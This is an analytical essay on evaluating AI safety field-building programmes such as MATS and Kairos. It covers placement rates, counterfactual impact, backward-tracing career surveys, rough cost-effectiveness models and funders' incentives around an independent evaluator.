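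But funders already use these proxies. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) quotes Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, presenting MATS as one of the organisation's most important early grants. Part of his evidence is MATS's own report that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, a placement rate that doesn't account for how many would be doing so without the programme.

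Kidd's objection applies mainly to V, the value of a newcomer's research, and hardly at all to p₁ − p₀, the share of participants who enter the field because of the programme. A critic who thinks MATS's research does harm needs p₁ − p₀ as much as a supporter does, because the size of the harm depends on it.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early, made a similar point in the discussion of Eevee's *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023), which was about projects meant to improve the long-term future. His team can find out how well it identifies known viruses in genetic data long before anyone knows whether this will prevent a catastrophe. CEvans replied that every step from there to a lower risk requires another guess. The same is true of field-building, but evaluators can at least test the first step.

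### Results that arrive too late

Kidd opposes a randomised trial partly because it would take too long. He says MATS has a "wartime mentality" in which every cohort counts, but its most valuable results, such as new organisations and important papers, typically appear 6 to 18 months after a cohort ends. He also asks what anyone would do with the trial's findings. They might help funders compare fellowships with academic grants or mass communication, but he thinks most of these already have plenty of money.

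One reply, from this year's audit, is that short timelines favour retrospective studies. A retrospective study needs no lottery, doesn't force mentors to take particular fellows and doesn't make any cohort worse. By December 2026, at least 18 months had passed since every admission decision made before June 2025, so the outcomes already exist and somebody only has to look them up. The result could be useful even in a field with plenty of money, because mentors are still scarce. If it showed that people already doing AI research gained little from MATS while newcomers gained a lot, mentors could take more newcomers.

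Claire Zabel, who worked at GiveWell before moving to Coefficient Giving, raised a different objection, about time, when Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for public estimates of what AI safety charities achieve. She argued that kinds of research come into and go out of fashion within a few years, and that an organisation that works with one political party can lose most of its value after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, can rely on studies that take years. Zabel's example took about eight years from start to publication, which is longer than much of the AI safety field has existed.

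Her argument is a good reason to distrust old weights for research topics. Conversion rates also go out of date, though probably more slowly. For example, SPAR has recently had an influx of weaker applicants, so a comparison of applicants from 2024 may not describe those of 2027.

### Who is qualified to judge

Kidd also argues that good evaluators would be hard to hire because they would need to understand new kinds of research and the strategy behind them. He suspects that Coefficient Giving employs most people with this knowledge, in which case its private assessments may be better than an outsider's. Their time is also valuable. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject promising proposals, or leave them waiting, because it had too few staff to assess them.

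One attempt to do without this expertise supports Kidd. *GiveWell for AI safety* describes about 20 hours its author spent trying out the evaluator's job for Manifund. The author started with more than 50 organisations and narrowed the search to nonprofits that try to make extremely advanced AI safe. Of the 13 that remained, six were publicly seeking donations, and the author could not confidently rank them.

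However, ranking research organisations is harder than evaluating a fellowship. An evaluator doesn't need a theory of AI risk to find out how many of a fellowship's near-miss applicants now work in the field. The evaluator could estimate the share of participants a programme brings into the field, and a grantmaker could decide what their work is worth. *What's wrong with grantmaking* proposes a similar division of labour for grants, in which specialists would diagnose what the field needs and design the projects, and grantmakers would only have to judge whether an applicant can carry them out.

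### What the arithmetic leaves out

The Center for AI Safety says its models ignore interactions between programmes, threshold effects, diffuse effects and learning, and accepts that any of these might be crucial. Learning matters most for new programmes, because organisers learn from the first edition how to run the next one.

The early history of MATS shows how much a cost-effectiveness model can leave out. In 2019, according to Berger, Coefficient Giving made its first grant, of $250,000, to what became MATS, then a side project by some Stanford students. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. If all the money had gone on those five, they would have cost $50,000 each, which is unremarkable for a research fellowship. An estimate based on that cohort alone would have left out the later cohorts of around 100, which produced nearly all of the grant's value.

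Coefficient Giving has taken this kind of benefit more seriously over the past year, at least in its work on charitable giving and careers. Its *Going bigger* reports a move towards "a broader view of impact" that includes influencing major funders and incubating organisations that later raise large sums.

But Berger chose MATS as an example because it succeeded. A donor also needs to know how many other side projects received similar grants and came to nothing. If one in 20 becomes another MATS, each success costs $5 million, which might still be a bargain, but if only one in 1,000 does, each costs $250 million. A funder could estimate the success rate from its own records.

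A modeller can also calculate how large an omitted benefit would have to be to change a decision. The Center scored the Atlas Fellowship at 4.7 QARYs per million dollars and a student group at 140. To match the student group, Atlas would need omitted benefits about 29 times as large as its modelled ones, even if the student group had no omitted benefits. A donor can judge whether that is plausible without measuring those benefits.

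### Numbers that lose their caveats

The Center for AI Safety warns readers not to take its numbers out of context, but people quote numbers because they are short. Even Sam Holton, a professional evaluator answering a careful question, compared AI Safety Camp with the wrong figure from the Center's model. CEvans thinks a final figure for a longtermist charity would seriously mislead less knowledgeable donors.

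A published score also gives programmes something to aim at, as 80,000 Hours found when it made a weighted total its target. Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, describes a public database of AI safety projects with reviews, and lists gaming and popularity contests among the database's risks. One commenter on the audit would skip evaluation and reward a talented manager for raising a short-term performance measure. That would recreate the problem 80,000 Hours had and give the manager a stronger incentive to aim for the measure.

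Programmes already publish figures without caveats, however, and a placement rate in a recruitment post is easier to misread than a model published with its inputs. Publishing the inputs also lets people correct them. Robert Miles and Michaël Trazzi could dispute the figures for their videos only because Abramovitch and Chen had released their spreadsheet. People outside Coefficient Giving cannot dispute the figures in its assessment of MATS in the same way.

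Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests attaching each estimate to a stated set of beliefs about AI, so readers can see what a million dollars would buy if those beliefs were true. CEvans would like charities to publish their own rough calculations, mainly for well-informed readers. Either approach would make it harder to quote an estimate as if everyone accepted its assumptions.

### How grantmakers decide

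Most large grants in this field depend on a person's judgement. Hazell describes reading a proposal, investigating it and writing a recommendation for senior staff, who often lack the time to look into it themselves. A grantmaker can ask for a different budget, or make the second half of a grant conditional on reaching milestones. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says success in grantmaking depends on judging people and projects, and describes every grant as an expensive decision made with too little information.

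Much of the evidence stays private. Hazell writes that many of the best results are too sensitive to describe, so he has to ask readers to trust him, and he advises people considering the job to ask grantmakers for more examples. Kidd expects that Coefficient Giving has investigated its other large grantees as thoroughly as MATS, and that this explains some of its confidence in them. A commenter from Manifund wishes Coefficient Giving would publish its rough calculations for grants above $10 million. Others think that revealing how it makes decisions could corrupt the process, presumably because applicants would tailor their proposals.

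Coefficient Giving's Effective Giving & Careers team, which is separate from the team that funds MATS, uses cost-effectiveness models for career programmes. This year it invited proposals from organisations that help people into high-impact careers in any of several causes. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports 474 applications and about $13.1 million for 28 organisations. For the most common type of grant, to career advice and fellowship programmes linked to effective altruism, staff estimated the number of career changes per unit of cost and compared it with a minimum standard. This method applies the simple model of cost per new researcher to more kinds of work.

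The team estimates that each dollar will produce about $5,500 of social benefit, based on about 85% of the grants. If those grants make up 85% of the money, the estimate implies that about $11 million will produce $61 billion of benefit. Coefficient Giving calls the estimates early and uncertain. The optimiser's curse has probably inflated them, since the team picked 28 of 474 applications partly using such estimates. The team correctly weighted the average by grant size, but the summary gives no calculation for any single grant, so a reader can't tell which assumptions produce the $5,500 figure.

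In the same retrospective, the team checks some of its own predictions, which is rarer. Staff had estimated a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications and expected to give away about $5 million. They concluded that they had underestimated the field's size and quality. They also found that applicants tracked their results in very different ways, and are considering a project to set clearer standards.

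Funders can also use forecasts as evidence. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* covers 18 AI safety proposals that were open on 31 July 2026, and considers donating nothing, part of the funding goal or all of it to each. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, the forecasts are about whether an AI company or a government institute will document its use of the tools in an official evaluation. The difference between the forecasts for no donation and a full donation is an estimate of what the donor's money adds, allowing for others who might fund the project instead. The method needs a clear outcome, so the exercise left out projects such as the workspace Mox.

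### Backward tracing

Most evaluations track what a programme's participants went on to do. Backward tracing instead involves asking people who already work in the field what brought them there. Coefficient Giving did this in 2020 and 2023.

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the first survey, run when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy. The funder invited people whom its staff and advisers expected to do especially valuable work, and 217 took part. The answers suggested a much flatter distribution of influence than the one staff had thought possible, in which a few efforts had more than 100 times the influence of the rest. An organisation's apparent importance depended partly on what else the survey counted. When respondents rated a list of organisations, writings and groups, organisations received 60% to 70% of the credit. On another measure, which also counted conversations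 with particular people, organisations received only about 40%, and individuals about 30%.

Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team reports results from the second survey in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Staff asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

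| Influence | Share who named it in their top four | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk | 11% | 37 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 2% | 6 |

Tracing can reveal influences that no programme would have thought to measure. One person Bergal interviewed said that a conversation in a hot tub at a student retreat led to his job. The surveys are also reasonable evidence that organised efforts have some effect on careers, because respondents often named a programme when they could have answered "my partner" or "curiosity".

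The answers have known biases. Bergal's team recruited some respondents through organisations that do capacity building, and respondents may have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because Coefficient Giving was asking. The 2023 answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was small or did not yet exist, so its 2% is weak evidence about MATS today.

#### Why tracing cannot give a cost per success

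Suppose ten people in the field name course A in a survey and ten name course B, so the courses look equally good. Course A taught 1,000 people and course B taught 20, each at $500 per person. If the survey reached everyone in the field, course A spent $50,000 for each person who named it, and course B spent $1,000.

A modeller could look up how many people each course taught, but would also need to know what share of the field answered the survey, and Coefficient Giving surveyed only people it invited. Dividing the Atlas Fellowship's $9 million budget by the six respondents who named it gives $1.5 million per person, but that figure is meaningless because nobody knows how many other Atlas students the survey missed, and many of the students were still too young to have started a career.

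Tracing also misses failures. Rose describes the 2020 survey as "primarily data about success stories", because it left out people who lost interest or never started. If course A had put off 30 people who would otherwise have joined the field, it would have shrunk the field by a net 20 people, but ten people would still have credited it.

It would help to ask the same questions of similar people who considered AI safety and chose something else, a design medical researchers call a case-control study. If 25% of people in the field had belonged to a university group, and so had 24% of those who chose something else, the university groups probably made little difference. Such a study would still not show whether determined people are more likely to join a group in the first place.

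Dividing credit among programmes and other influences is also difficult. Bergal asked several people how they came to work on AI safety, and chose the examples herself. Nanda named online fiction he read at 14, a summer programme, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships, among other things. Marius Hobbhahn, who credits MATS with the existence of Apollo Research, also named a personal grant, encouragement from people in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the donors who provided Apollo's first money. His account gives no way to divide the credit among them.

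#### Kairos's 80 people

Before announcing its $50 million grant, Kairos had an AI agent search its records of past participants for people who now work full-time in AI safety, then checked each match by hand. It reports finding roughly 80, but does not say how many participants' records it searched. Kairos calls the estimate conservative. It also thinks a large fraction of the 80 moved into the field mainly because of its programmes, based on surveys before and after each programme and because many of the 80 had been through no other programme.

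Because this method starts with participants, Kairos could divide its successes by the total number of people who took part, which is impossible with a survey of the field. If Kairos published that total, readers could calculate a placement rate instead of seeing only a list of successes.

#### Bergal's argument for capacity building

Bergal argues that if you can persuade an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety in the time you would have spent on a little direct work, you nearly double your lifetime impact. This depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade people. Bergal offers the surveys as evidence on the second point, and concludes that many recent hires at organisations such as METR and Redwood Research could do more good by founding or joining field-building organisations.

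Bergal accepts that she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. Roughly, at a 20% annual discount rate, a researcher's next year of work is worth about 0.9 years of research done today. An equally able recruit who starts in six months and never leaves is worth about 4.0 years. A year of recruiting is therefore at least as valuable as a year of research if it brings in at least 0.22 such people (0.9 ÷ 4.0), or about one every four or five years. If research stops mattering in three years, the recruit is worth only 1.7 years, and recruiting would need to bring in about 0.5 people a year.

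The surveys don't give this number, because they don't show how many years of field-building work went into the careers they describe. Kairos's records allow a rough estimate. It had three staff in January and 12 when it announced the grant, so its 80 placements took perhaps ten staff-years. If only one in ten of those placed was an equally able person who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, Kairos brought in 0.8 such people per staff-year and met both requirements. This estimate ignores Kairos's spending and its mentors' time, and some of the 80 placements may date from before it took over programmes such as SPAR. The case for field-building still looks fairly strong if the one-in-ten figure is right, which a comparison with rejected applicants could test.

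Bergal also acknowledges that field-building can do harm. One commenter on her essay argues that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of earlier efforts to get people working on existential risk, which would make the total effect of those efforts strongly negative. Bergal replies that the total must also include the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk, and that without it the world would face the same dangers with less awareness of them. Surveys of people who stayed in the field can't settle this disagreement.

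### A GiveWell for AI safety

GiveWell publishes its estimates for health charities so that any donor can check them. People have tried something similar for AI safety several times. A writer called Larks reviewed the field's organisations every year until 2021, then stopped because the work had become huge and painful, and it was never clear how many people it helped. Nuño Sempere published rough models of some organisations in 2021. Impact Markets asked donors to pool their knowledge in a "charity evaluator for AI safety". Abramovitch and Chen ranked YouTube channels, but by April 2026 Manifund had no other such projects planned.

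Kidd endorses the idea of an evaluator, and Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, said in 2023 that he would love to fund a good attempt at one. A donor in the same discussion gave the lack of an evaluator as a reason for not giving to longtermist causes at all.

It has been difficult to find someone to pay for an evaluator. Joel Becker reported in 2023 that he had taken early steps towards one but that funders' lack of interest had held him back. GiveWell serves many small donors, while a few large funders with their own staff provide most of the money for AI safety. Austin Chen of Manifund points out that two of these funders, Coefficient Giving and Longview, will receive money either way, and that publishing their analyses would only expose them to criticism. AI Safety Camp paid $10,000 for its assessment, so at that price similar assessments of all 17 programmes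 in the audit would cost $170,000. That is about 0.1% of the more than $150 million that Bergal's team gave away in 2025, although a study with a proper comparison group would cost more.

New donors may change this. Brooks expects billions of dollars to come from AI company employees and others who have no access to the established funders' private conversations. His database is for people with $100,000 to more than $10 million to give, and he planned to test it with a $1 million round of grants of $5,000 to $50,000. These donors need an evaluator more than Coefficient Giving does, because they often have to guess why a large funder has not supported a project. The funder may have rejected it for a good reason or never received an application. *GiveWell for AI safety* therefore asks Coefficient Giving and Longview to publish more of their reasoning.

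Every likely sponsor has a conflict of interest. Kidd says he would fund an evaluator if it would not have to judge MATS. Coefficient Giving would be paying for a verdict on its own grants. Manifund hosts fundraising for some of the projects the evaluator would rate. AI company employees would be paying someone to decide whether a job on their employer's safety team counts as a success. The field is also small and friendly, and Chen thinks an evaluator would need a thick skin to criticise people they know. These problems would be smaller if several funders pooled their money and had no right to see or change findings before publication, though Brooks's main funder is a single anonymous donor.

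### Decisions a rough model can serve

Larsen defended rough estimates by making two of them on the spot. His unit was the microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that AI destroys humanity's future. He gave a project to regulate the training of advanced AI a 4% chance of success and assumed that success would lower the risk by one percentage point, so the project was worth 400 microdooms. For MATS, he assumed that 3,000 person-years of work had solved 1% of the problem of aligning AI, and that solving all of it was half of what humanity needs. On those assumptions, a year of research by an average MATS fellow is worth about 1.7 microdooms.

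Larsen called both estimates terrible, so the law's apparent equivalence to 240 fellows is not a reason to fund it. The calculation is more useful for finding which assumptions matter most. Larsen added that a badly designed law might do harm, with a possible effect of −5 points. If the chance of that is above one in six, the project's expected effect is negative. Two donors who disagree about the law would therefore do better to discuss how likely it is to go wrong, since no plausible change to the estimate for MATS would matter as much.

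A donor can also use a rough model to test whether one programme is worse than another on every assumption they find plausible. They set each disputed input to the plausible value that most favours the seemingly weaker programme, and drop that programme if it still scores lower. This can work even when neither score means much by itself.

Finally, funders can use a model to work out what a grant would have to achieve. If a donor is willing to pay $100,000 for each additional person in the field, Kairos's $50 million has to bring in 500 people in two years, about six times as many as it has placed so far. The grant may also be worthwhile in other ways, since some of the money will go to new organisations and a shared database of candidates. The grant's supporters can then say which of these results they expect to justify it.

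A rough model is little use for choosing between two similar bootcamps, because its errors are larger than any likely difference between them. A donor who is unsure whether more safety research helps can't use it to decide whether to support field-building at all, because that belief determines whether the estimate is positive or negative. A model of past cohorts also can't show whether a bootcamp's new director is any good, so a grantmaker still has to talk to people who have worked with her.
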